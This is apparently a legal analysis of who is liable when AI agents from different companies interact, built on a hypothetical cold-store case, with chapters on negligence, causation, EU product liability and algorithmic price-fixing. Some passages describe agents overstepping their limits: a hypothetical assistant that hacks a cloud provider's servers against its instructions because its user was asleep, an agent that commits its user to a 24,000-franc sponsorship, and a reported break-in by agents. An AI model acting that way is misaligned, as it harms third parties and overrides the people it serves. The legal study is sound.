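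Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts can avoid much of the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining what happened inside a model, by asking whether the defendant acted reasonably or whether its product had a defective design. Neither question depends on anyone's state of mind. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks American tort law needs only targeted changes. But reasonable conduct is harder to define when agents interact, because the value of one company's precautions depends on what the others do.

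### What a careful company would have done

American courts sometimes assess precautions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. Suppose the events in the cold store had a 5% chance of happening in any year, and each company could have taken one precaution:

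| Company | Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bring orders forward only once after a dip | $20,000 | $600,000 | $30,000 |
| B | Send A a plain stock count | $10,000 | $600,000 | $30,000 |
| C | Check that a bay is empty before cutting the cooling | $25,000 | $900,000 | $45,000 |

Each precaution costs less than it saves, so all three companies look careless. But these savings are calculated with the other two companies behaving as they actually did. If each company may instead assume that the others take their precautions, none of them was careless. If C checks its bays, nothing spoils, so A's and B's precautions save nothing. If A and B take their precautions, the first dip still costs the clinic $300,000, so C's check saves $15,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

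Courts generally let people assume that others will take care until they have reason to expect otherwise. This helps A and B more than C. Bookings can be wrong for many reasons, and some tenants, like the clinic, may not use the booking system at all. C's agent is therefore more likely to cut the cooling to a full bay than A's and B's agents are to get into a loop. C's decision to treat "no booking" as "empty bay" seems the easiest of the three to criticise.

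The clinic could also complain that the companies tested their agents only separately, but it would have to show that a joint test would have prevented the loss. As explained earlier, all three agents would have passed a joint test based on the booking system's data, because that data did not include the vaccines. The lack of a joint test therefore matters only if a careful tester would also have checked what was in the building.

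The companies might reply that hardly anyone tests an agent with the other companies' agents it will deal with. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but an American appeals court found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

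It is less clear which company behind an agent should have taken the precautions. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on how English law applies to unintended harm from AI. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the panel thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without people. In *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects negligence claims to fall on application developers and deployers in particular. The firm calls them the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass the cost up to the model developer. In the cold store example, the model developers could hardly have known how a warehouse uses its bookings, but C could have found out by asking.

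### Whom the companies had to protect

A careless company is liable only to people it owed a duty of care, and only for harm of a foreseeable type. A, B and C would probably all argue that nobody could have predicted this chain of events.

That argument is weaker than it sounds. IMDA's working group distinguished between foreseeing a type of harm and foreseeing how it happens, and courts generally require only the first. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns were a foreseeable danger of the lamps, although the explosion was not. Similarly, C could foresee that cutting the cooling might spoil goods, even if it could not foresee why the bookings would be wrong.

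A is in a better position. The obvious dangers of ordering too early are wasted money and shortages for other customers. Spoilt vaccines are a different type of harm, and not an obvious one unless A knew that the bookings also controlled the cooling. The same is true of B.

Some members of IMDA's group went further and suggested that companies have foreseen even unforeseeable failures, because they now know that agents behave unpredictably. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that foreseeing failures as a class can help to establish a duty, but points out that it doesn't divide fault among several parties. Knowing only that agents are unpredictable also gives companies little idea of what to guard against. It is more convincing to claim that companies can foresee one particular kind of failure, in which two agents react to each other's output and turn a small change into a large one.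 Companies have had a well-known example since the Flash Crash of 2010, and they can respond with limits, alarms and pauses.

Foreseeability alone could create a duty with no clear limit. B's stock figure might affect A, A's suppliers, their hauliers and anyone waiting for a delivery. Singapore's courts therefore also require proximity, a sufficiently close relationship between the defendant and the claimant. IMDA's group worried that a system provider that owed a duty to everyone its agent might affect would in effect owe one to the whole world. Some members thought control could establish proximity, since a company that decides where and how an agent acts should have the likely victims in mind.

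For physical damage, what an agent controls sets a fairly clear limit on its company's duty. C's agent could damage only goods in the bays it cooled, so C would owe a duty to a small and identifiable group of owners. A's and B's agents controlled orders and figures whose effects could spread much further. A court could therefore hold that C owed the clinic a duty and that A and B did not, although all three agents helped cause the loss.

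### Alice's agent

IMDA's group applied negligence law to a case it invented. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from company Y, whose terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for its actions. Cloud provider Z hosts a document containing her name, phone number and card details. She tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

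Alice later wants a place in a sought-after class. Booking starts at midnight, so she leaves the job to the agent. Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack prolongs the outage and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent had identified the hack as a high-impact action, but it went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full.

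The group considered what each party could reasonably have done:

- The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, added safeguards against illegal acts and disclosed the remaining weaknesses.
- The tooling provider's browser software worked correctly, so the question was whether it should also have blocked dangerous actions.
- Y could have tested whether the agent took illegal actions and provided features for human approval.
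- Alice could have watched the agent, but constant supervision would be a heavy burden for someone using a general-purpose assistant.
- Z had taken industry-standard security measures.

The group recognised that the harm could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. In that case, nobody would be liable in negligence, and Z and its customers would bear their own losses.

Alice's agent departed from its instructions, so her case is not an interaction harm. The clinic would find it harder than Z to prove carelessness, because no cold-store agent did anything as obviously wrong as hacking, but easier to show that its loss was not too remote. The group thought hacking was arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant that handles daily errands, whereas spoilt goods are an ordinary risk of cutting the cooling. Now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, companies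 will find it harder to argue that hacking by an agent is unforeseeable.

A victim's own precautions can matter too. The group asked whether businesses such as Z should protect themselves against agents specifically, for example with tests that block automated visitors. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UKJT's statement confirms that courts can reduce damages for a claimant who was also careless. If the clinic stored $900,000 worth of vaccines without a temperature alarm of its own, A, B and C would certainly argue that its damages should be reduced.

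### Acts that are harmless alone and wrongful together

Courts dealt with combinations of individually harmless acts long before software existed. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), an English judge compared an obstructed right of way to a path full of wheelbarrows. One wheelbarrow may inconvenience nobody, but if a hundred people each leave one, none of them can escape responsibility by saying that a single wheelbarrow does no harm.

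*Lambton v Mellish* (1894) applied this principle to noise. Two rival caterers at Ashtead Common ran merry-go-rounds with organs, and a neighbour asked the court to stop the noise. One caterer argued that he should answer only for his own, smaller organ. Mr Justice Chitty held that if two people's acts add up to a wrong, "each being aware of what the other is doing", a court can act against both. He ordered each caterer to restrain his own share of the noise.

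American law has a similar rule. Under § 840E of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a defendant can be liable for its own contribution to a nuisance even if others also contributed. The treatise *Prosser and Keeton on Torts* explains that a small contribution can be wrongful because what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, including what others are doing. Suppose a stream can safely absorb 100 kilograms of waste a day. A factory that releases 40 kilograms does no harm alone, but releasing the same amount may be unreasonable if its owner knows that two other factories already release 40 kilograms each.

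In *Lambton*, the combination is part of what makes each person's conduct wrongful. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes a different kind of example from the UKJT's statement. Two waste plants, one of them run by an AI system, negligently release equal amounts of pollution into a river, and the total exceeds a threshold. Each plant is careless regardless of what the other does, so the only difficulty is proving causation, which the next section covers.

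The principle fits the cold store well, except that it requires knowledge. Each caterer could hear the other's organ, but A's agent detected only a falling stock figure, B's only orders speeding up, and C's only bays without bookings. Nobody had to read the agents' messages as they were exchanged, so perhaps no person at any of the companies knew what was happening.

A court would then have to decide whether a company knows what its agent's data shows. *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades, suggests two answers. Quoine had failed to update some security credentials, which cut its exchange off from outside market prices. The majority considered only what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a serious error.

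Under the majority's approach, A, B and C would know only what their staff had known when they set up the agents, and *Lambton* would rarely apply. The dissenting approach would help the clinic more. A reasonable warehouse manager who saw seven orders in a row brought forward would probably suspect a problem, so A and B might have the necessary knowledge. C would not, because nothing in its bookings looked unusual.

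IMDA's group saw problems with both approaches. The majority was considering programs that follow fixed rules, and applying its test to agents could let companies disclaim anything they had not expected. The dissent's approach makes outcomes harder to predict because they depend on what a court later considers reasonable. For agents, a sensible compromise would be to treat a company as knowing what a careful deployer would have noticed in its own logs.

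*Lambton* has other limits as a precedent for the clinic. The neighbour wanted an order to stop the noise, not compensation for past harm. The case also concerned private nuisance, which in England protects people with rights over land. The clinic probably had only goods in the building, so it would have to apply the reasoning to a negligence claim. The principle would have been much more useful if the clinic had found one warm bay and told all three companies why it was warm. Each company would then have known about the others' agents, and carrying on unchanged would have been hard to defend.

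### Defect claims in the United States

In theory, a product liability claim does not require proof of carelessness. In the United States, a court must first treat the agent as a product rather than a service. The claimant must then show a defect, usually by proposing a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. For C's agent, that could be a version that checks for goods before it cuts the cooling.

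The component parts doctrine determines when the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product. Under § 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the maker is liable in two situations:

- The part itself was defective and caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

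A company that sells a sound valve to a boiler manufacturer is therefore not liable for a badly designed boiler, unless it helped design the boiler. This rule makes sense when an engineer chooses each part and someone is responsible for the whole. Srinivasan points out that an orchestrator may instead choose other companies' agents while it is running. A court would then have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer is the "assembler" of a product whose parts it never specified.

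The cold store case is even harder to fit into the doctrine because it has no orchestrator. A's, B's and C's agents affected one another through messages and a database, and no company sold the combination as a product. The clinic could argue that one agent was defective by itself, but would struggle to find anyone liable for the defective combination.

A court might also consider the tests from two asbestos cases. In *O'Neil v Crane* (2012), California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. In *Air and Liquid Systems v DeVries* (2019), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court required a manufacturer to warn of dangers from a part it did not supply. This duty applies if the product requires the part, the manufacturer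 has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this.

By analogy, if C's agent cannot work without a booking system, its maker might have to warn customers not to rely on bookings alone. The makers of A's and B's agents have a better defence, because neither agent needs a refrigeration system to work.

### The EU directive on defective products

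European law deals with connected products more directly. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The cold-store agents were in use in March, before the new rules' cut-off date of 9 December 2026, so the 1985 directive would cover them. However, a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning, so an agent that changes enough after the cut-off date could come under the new rules.

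The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by the same date. In early December it was unclear how many would be ready. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

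Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so an agent can match its specification and still be defective. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that can be expected to be used with the product, including through interconnection. According to a recital in the explanatory introduction, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so a general disclaimer like the one in Alice's case would not protect an agent's maker.

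A court would ask whether the maker of C's agent should have expected a booking system to contain errors, including errors that other agents had produced. It probably should have. It is less certain whether A's and B's agents were "used together" with C's, since the agents' owners never chose to combine them.

Under Article 8 of the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that caused the defect. A component can be a digital service, such as one that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, which is similar to what C's agent does for the building. The component's maker is liable only if the product's manufacturer controlled the integration or connection of the component, for instance by consenting to it. Making a connection technically possible does not count as consent, so the maker of an agent that supports A2A does not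 become responsible for every agent that contacts it. The interaction between agents matters when a court decides whether each maker's own agent was defective.

A deployer can also count as a manufacturer. The definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so C could be liable as a manufacturer if it had built its agent itself. B could also argue that its stock figure was only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The patient would reply that the software that produced the figure was defective.

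**What the claimant has to prove.** The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 allows presumptions that the defendant can rebut:

| What is presumed | What triggers the presumption | Use in a case like the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose required evidence | Useful if a maker withholds its logs |
| Defect | The product breaches safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | Limited, because few such rules are likely to cover these agents |
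| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | None, because every agent worked as designed |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Useful against the maker of C's agent once the defect is proven |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that what it cannot prove is likely | Probably the most useful |

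To use the last presumption, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make proof difficult. But they still have to show that the agent was probably defective or probably caused the damage, depending on which of these they cannot prove. They may be able to do this for C's agent, but it is much harder for B's, which withheld a reasonable amount of stock and reported the rest.

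A maker can also escape liability under Article 11 if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Countries may exclude this defence for certain products. Because so much research on feedback loops has been published, a maker would struggle to argue that the general danger was undiscoverable, but might succeed for a very unusual combination of agents.

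None of this helps the clinic recover its $900,000, because only natural persons can claim. A self-employed doctor who owned the same vaccines could not recover their value either, because they were for professional use only. If the clinic unknowingly used a spoilt vaccine and the patient later caught the disease, the patient could claim for the illness, including medical costs and lost income. An insurer that had paid those costs could bring the claim if it had taken over the patient's rights. If several makers were liable for the illness, each could be required to pay the full amount.

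The directive does not apply in the United Kingdom. In its draft statement, the UKJT did not expect AI to complicate product liability cases there. Its example was a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house, where it doesn't matter exactly why the fire started. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, objected that AI will make it even harder to identify the right defendant. The cold-store case supports this objection, because the clinic knows what happened to its vaccines but not whose product to blame.

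### Claims that depend on someone else's wrong

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. The UKJT concludes that an AI agent's deployer is not vicariously liable for what the agent does, because this liability can arise only from the wrong of another legal person, which an AI system is not. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

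American lawyers call the same rule *respondeat superior*. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task with an employee who goes on a "frolic" of their own, for which the employer is usually not liable. The comparison is of little use here because none of the cold-store agents drifted. Even if a court treated the agents as employees, the clinic would still have to identify a wrong that one of them had committed. Srinivasan adds that once agents delegate work to other companies' agents on their own, it may be impossible to find a principal who authorised the harmful action.

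Non-delegable duties are more promising, but they are rare. Someone who owes such a duty cannot avoid liability by giving the work to a contractor. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a school authority could owe this duty to a pupil who was injured in a swimming lesson run by contractors. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, the UKJT gives the example of a hospital trust that uses an outside developer's diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from the developer.

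A, B and C had not taken on the care of the clinic or its vaccines, so they probably owed it no such duty. But the clinic might owe one to its patients. A patient harmed by a spoilt vaccine could then sue the clinic even if it had been careful. The outcome is less clear if nobody had been careless, because *Woodland* concerned negligence by the contractor.

The law of agency determines when one person can make contracts for another. It does not directly apply to AI agents, because they are not people, but courts may still borrow its ideas about authority. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to seek access, but not to commit him to that payment. Courts could use ideas about authority to decide whether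 he owes the money, but those ideas would not give an outsider like the clinic a claim.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Yao notes that this bars autonomy only as a standalone defence. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. If the clinic sued in California, C could not escape liability by saying that its agent had decided to cut the cooling, but it could argue that A's and B's agents had corrupted the bookings. A and B could argue that spoilt vaccines were unforeseeable. Srinivasan points out that the law does not specify which company is responsible when several companies' systems interact.

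### Losses that are only financial

A claimant who proves carelessness may still recover nothing if it lost only money. Negligence law usually compensates people for injury, damage to their property and the financial consequences of either. In England and much of the United States, it generally excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or damage to the claimant's own property. The main exceptions involve special relationships, such as between adviser and client.

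In negligence cases, English courts usually compensate lost profit only when it results from physical damage to the claimant's property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workers carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting metal. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 profit it would have made on four more batches, which it couldn't melt while the power was off.

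The clinic's $900,000 loss counts as property damage if it owned the vaccines. If a wholesaler still owned them and the clinic had to pay for any damage under its contract, the clinic's loss could be purely economic. In *The Aliakmon* (1986), the House of Lords rejected a claim by a buyer who bore the risk of damage to a cargo of steel but did not yet own it. A travel company that had to cancel trips because its customers could not get vaccinated would have no claim either. Singapore's courts are more open to claims of this kind because they apply the same test of duty to every type of loss.

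This exclusion could matter more for AI agents than for most machines, because so much of their work is placing orders, setting prices and making payments. Customers who overpaid because several pricing agents kept prices high have lost only money, so they would have to rely on competition or consumer law instead of negligence.

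## What courts do when several causes cannot be separated

Even if the clinic proves that a company was careless, it still has to connect that carelessness to the spoilt vaccines. This is fairly straightforward in the cold-store case, because under the but-for test A's and C's agents each caused the full $900,000 loss and B's caused $600,000 of it. But a second cooling agent or a missing log could make the test fail. Courts have developed several exceptions for such cases, almost all of which apply only to defendants that acted wrongfully.

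### Causes that were each enough

In *Anderson v Minneapolis, St Paul & Sault Ste Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a locomotive merged with other fires and burned the claimant's property. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the railway because its fire had been a substantial factor in the damage, even though the railway could argue that the property would have burned anyway.

Under Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, if each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each act counts as a cause. The NESS test leads to the same result.

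The rule covers the earlier example in which C's agent and company D's agent cut the cooling at the same moment. If C was careless, it can't escape liability by pointing to D's command. This holds whether or not D was careless, because the commentary to § 27 applies the rule even when the competing cause is innocent. Older decisions were less favorable to injured parties. In *Kingston v Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), Wisconsin's Supreme Court said that a railway would not be liable if the other fire had a natural origin. Section 27 does not cover the example in which D's command came late, because C's agent had already cut the cooling by then.

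### Causes that were enough only in combination

The leading English authority on material contribution to damage is a Scottish appeal, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker developed a lung disease after years of breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from hammers, for which no effective protection existed, and some from grinders whose extraction system his employer had failed to maintain. He couldn't show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the grinder dust had contributed more than negligibly to the disease.

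In its final statement, the UKJT sees no reason in principle why this approach could not apply to AI. According to Mishcon de Reya, several parties must each have breached a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, although no contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) adds the condition that the harm would not have occurred without the wrongdoers' combined actions. These conditions seem narrower than those in *Bonnington*, where there was one wrongdoer and some of the dust did not come from a breach of duty.

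The UKJT's example is the pair of waste plants mentioned in the previous section, one run by people and the other by an AI system. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe it, the example may not need the doctrine at all. Suppose damage begins at 100 kilograms of waste:

- If each plant releases 60 kilograms, removing either release prevents the damage. Both pass the but-for test.
- If each releases 110 kilograms, either release is enough, as with the fires.
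- If a third plant joins them and all three release 60 kilograms, no release is enough alone, but any two are. Removing one plant therefore changes nothing, and the claimant needs the doctrine.

The use of AI does not change this arithmetic. The claimant still has to show that the company operating the AI-run plant was negligent.

Agents could easily produce the three-plant pattern. Suppose a bay storing vaccines has three cooling units, each controlled by an agent from a different company (A, B or C), and stays cold as long as two are running. All three agents switch off their units to save electricity, and the vaccines spoil. If all three companies were careless, each materially contributed to the loss. If only C was careless, it would probably not be liable, because the vaccines would have spoilt even if its agent had left its unit on.

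### One careless company among several

In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters fired shotguns at a quail, towards a third hunter, Charles Summers. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Both hunters were equally likely to have fired it, so Summers could not prove his case against either. California's Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters because both had been careless towards him. Each was liable for the whole injury unless he could show that the pellet wasn't his.

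Courts call this alternative liability. It normally requires the claimant to sue everyone who could have caused the harm and to show that each acted wrongfully. Suppose C and D could both cut the cooling remotely, and the building's system recorded one command but not who sent it. If both companies had let their agents act without checking for goods, each would have to prove that its agent did not send the command, which would favor the company with better logs. If D's agent had always checked first, D would not have been careless, and the clinic would have to prove that C's agent sent the command.

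European countries treat such cases differently. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the European Commission set up, gives the example of a surgical robot that cuts a patient's artery. Either the surgeon made a mistake or the robot carried out the surgeon's movements wrongly. In some countries neither would be liable because the patient can't prove which happened. In most, both would be liable for the full loss. A newer approach makes each party liable in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. If there were a 70% chance that C's agent sent the command and a 30% chance that D's did, C would owe the clinic $630,000 and D would owe $270,000. The clinic would then bear the risk that one of them could not pay.

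The expert group also suggests adding up the likelihoods of the possible causes for which one company is responsible. If a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian, the robot may have been defective, the retailer may have missed an update or an employee may have overloaded it. A hacker or some teenagers may also have interfered. If the retailer's possible causes are together much more likely than the rest, the retailer should have to prove that none of them caused the injury. The clinic could use this rule against C if nobody knew whether a bad setting or a missed update had affected C's agent. The clinic could not use the rule to combine causes for which A, B and C are separately responsible.

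### An increase in risk

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after successive employers negligently exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable.

In *Barker v Corus* (2006), one of the workers had also exposed himself to asbestos while self-employed. The House of Lords still applied the exception, but limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma a few months later. Under both rules, claimants still had to show that each defendant had breached its duty.

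Mandagere reports that the UKJT thinks the "black box" nature of AI might lead courts to a similar approach. Rerunning the incident often gives a claimant better evidence, though. If an agent never prevents a loss that would otherwise happen, the chance that it made the difference is roughly

(loss rate with the agent − loss rate without it) ÷ loss rate with the agent

In the earlier example of reruns, the full loss occurred in 85 of 100 runs with B's agent and 10 of 100 with a plain stock count. This puts the probability that B's agent caused the loss at (85 − 10) ÷ 85, or about 88%, which satisfies the ordinary civil standard of more than 50%. If the figures were 30 and 20, the probability would be only about 33%, and the clinic would have to rely on *Fairchild*.

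The *Fairchild* exception might not apply here. English courts have used it mainly for asbestos, and in *Barker* Lord Hoffmann thought the sources of risk had to cause harm in the same way. Two agents that cut the cooling might meet that condition, but an agent that moves orders and one that switches off bays probably would not. Also, the cause in *Fairchild* could not be proved because of a limit in scientific knowledge, rather than because evidence was missing.

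Courts have a separate principle for evidence that is missing because of the defendant's breach. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels on its ships, and the Court of Appeal said judges should view the claimant's evidence generously. According to Mandagere, the UKJT thinks this could apply to a developer that should have recorded an AI system's inputs but didn't.

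### Liability by market share

Judith Sindell blamed her illness on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Around 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay the percentage of her damages that matched its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the drug her mother took.

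The rule works because every company made DES to the same formula, so each one's market share roughly reflects the harm it caused. Agents are rarely this interchangeable, since even those that run on the same model have different instructions, tools and permissions. The rule might suit a case in which several vendors sold cooling agents with an identical defective component and no record showed whose agent the building had used. A vendor with 40% of the market would then owe $360,000 of the clinic's loss. The rule does not suit the clinic's actual case, because the clinic knows who ran the agents and each agent had a different job.

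### Acting together

Under the doctrine of concerted action, someone can be liable for harm that another person directly caused. In *Bierczynski v Rogers* (1968), two drivers were racing on a public road in Delaware when one hit a third car. The other racer stopped before reaching it, but the court held him liable too because he had joined the race.

Under section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, as Yao summarises it, a defendant can be liable for harm another party causes if it acts with that party under a common plan, knowingly gives substantial help to that party's breach of duty, or substantially helps bring about a wrongful result while breaching a duty of its own.

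A person who agreed to another's wrongful act, or knowingly helped with it, can fairly be made to pay for the harm. Without the requirement of agreement or knowledge, any business that unknowingly helped a wrongdoer could owe the victim's entire loss. In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, whose algorithms had recommended the Islamic State group's content to users. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the algorithms treated that content like any other, and the companies had not consciously participated in the attack.

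B's stock figures helped cause A's early orders, but neither company had agreed to endanger anyone's goods or knew it was doing so. The third route under § 876 does not require an agreement, but the clinic would again have to show that B breached a duty. The answer would be different if staff at A, B and C had noticed the loop and agreed to leave it running because it saved electricity.

### What counts as agreement between users of an algorithm

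American competition law similarly forbids rivals to agree on prices but lets each independently follow the others' prices, even if customers end up paying just as much. So when rivals use the same pricing software, courts have to decide whether the rivals used it to agree on prices.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents. In late 2022, tenants began suing the company and about 50 large landlords, alleging that the software allowed landlords to collude. A federal court in Tennessee has now approved settlements worth almost $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). In May 2026, a North Carolina judge also approved RealPage's settlement with the US Justice Department (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under that settlement, RealPage will stop using competitors' confidential data when its software calculates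 rents, and stop training its models on data from active leases (MLex, 2026, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*).

The settlements leave open whether the landlords had an illegal agreement. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), an agreement filed in June with one of the landlords, expressly makes no finding or admission of liability. Some claims may continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement made their claims moot.

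Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) compares two appeals in which claimants said that casino hotels had used the same software to keep room rates high. To prove a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, claimants must show that the hotels had an agreement with one another (the "rim") as well as contracts with the software vendor (the "hub").

In *Gibson v Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels. The claimants had dropped their hub-and-spoke theory on appeal. They also did not allege that the hotels' software shared one hotel's confidential data with another or that hotels had to accept its recommendations.

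In *Cornish-Adebiyi v Caesars* (July 2026), the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to allow an algorithmic price-fixing claim to proceed, in a case against Atlantic City hotels. The claimants alleged that the hotels' pricing software used every hotel's current confidential data, that the hotels accepted about 90% of its recommendations, and that it scored them on how often they overrode it. The court thought these facts, which the claimants still have to prove, could show that each hotel had joined a common plan, even if the hotels never communicated directly.

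The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) changed the state's competition law from 1 January 2026. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing someone into adopting such an algorithm's recommendations. The definition covers any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Claimants no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, but they must still allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) notes that lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data.

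None of these rules clearly covers the pricing agents in the experiments described earlier, which kept prices high by watching each other's prices. AB 325's definition is not limited to confidential data, so it might cover two sellers that used the same agent, but those sellers would still not have agreed to anything or coerced anyone. The cold-store companies are even less likely to be liable on this basis, because A's and B's agents exchanged data and acted on it automatically only to buy and count goods.

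### Yao's proposal for people and their agents

Yao uses concerted action to decide who should pay when a person and an agent carry out a task together. The proposal starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity, in which participants intend to act together, fit their plans together, respond to each other, remain committed and know all this about one another. Yao does not think AI systems can really meet these conditions. The point of the comparison is to find where the agent's actions departed from the person's plan. A court would check the log for four things:

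1. Did the person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects third parties, without asking for confirmation?

If the agent pursued the person's goal by a method the person never approved, Yao would treat the agent much like an independent contractor. Responsibility would usually fall on the developer or deployer that failed to restrict it. In the Davos case, for example, a court would ask whether the agent had a spending cap. If the agent replaced the person's goal with one of its own, the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

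The fourth question could help the clinic. C's agent was pursuing its assigned goal within its permissions, but cutting the cooling could irreversibly damage other people's goods, so C arguably should have required confirmation. But the framework covers the relationship between one person and one agent, and doesn't make A or B responsible for what C's agent did. A's and B's agents responded to each other but met none of Bratman's other conditions.

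### The commercial and technological unit

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a different basis for holding companies liable together, which does not require that they planned or knew of any wrong. It applies when companies cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to supply parts of a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that makes someone liable, but not which part, all the companies that might be responsible are liable for the full loss.

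In the group's example, burglars break into a smart home and the alarm system fails to alert the police. Separate companies supplied the alarm, the smart-home equipment and the platform that connects them, and contracts govern how the parts work together. If the homeowner can rule out the installer and outside causes but can't tell which of the three parts failed, all three companies are liable. The internet provider is normally not part of the unit because the equipment works with any provider, but it could be if the companies sold its service as part of the package.

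To decide what counts as a unit, courts would consider whether the companies market the parts together, how much the parts depend on one another technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. The group argues that companies could otherwise split one product into separate parts to avoid responsibility. The companies are also better placed than the victim to control how the parts interact, and they can agree in advance on how to share the cost.

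Agents that first meet at run time will usually fail this test. An orchestrator might find another company's agent in a directory, use it for ten seconds and never contact it again. Their companies may have had no chance to agree on who would pay for any harm. A2A lets the two agents work together, but it also lets each work with thousands of others, so their connection resembles the one between a smart home and an interchangeable internet provider. Agents that a marketplace vets and sells as a tested combination would be much more likely to pass, even if software chose the particular agents only when a customer made a request.

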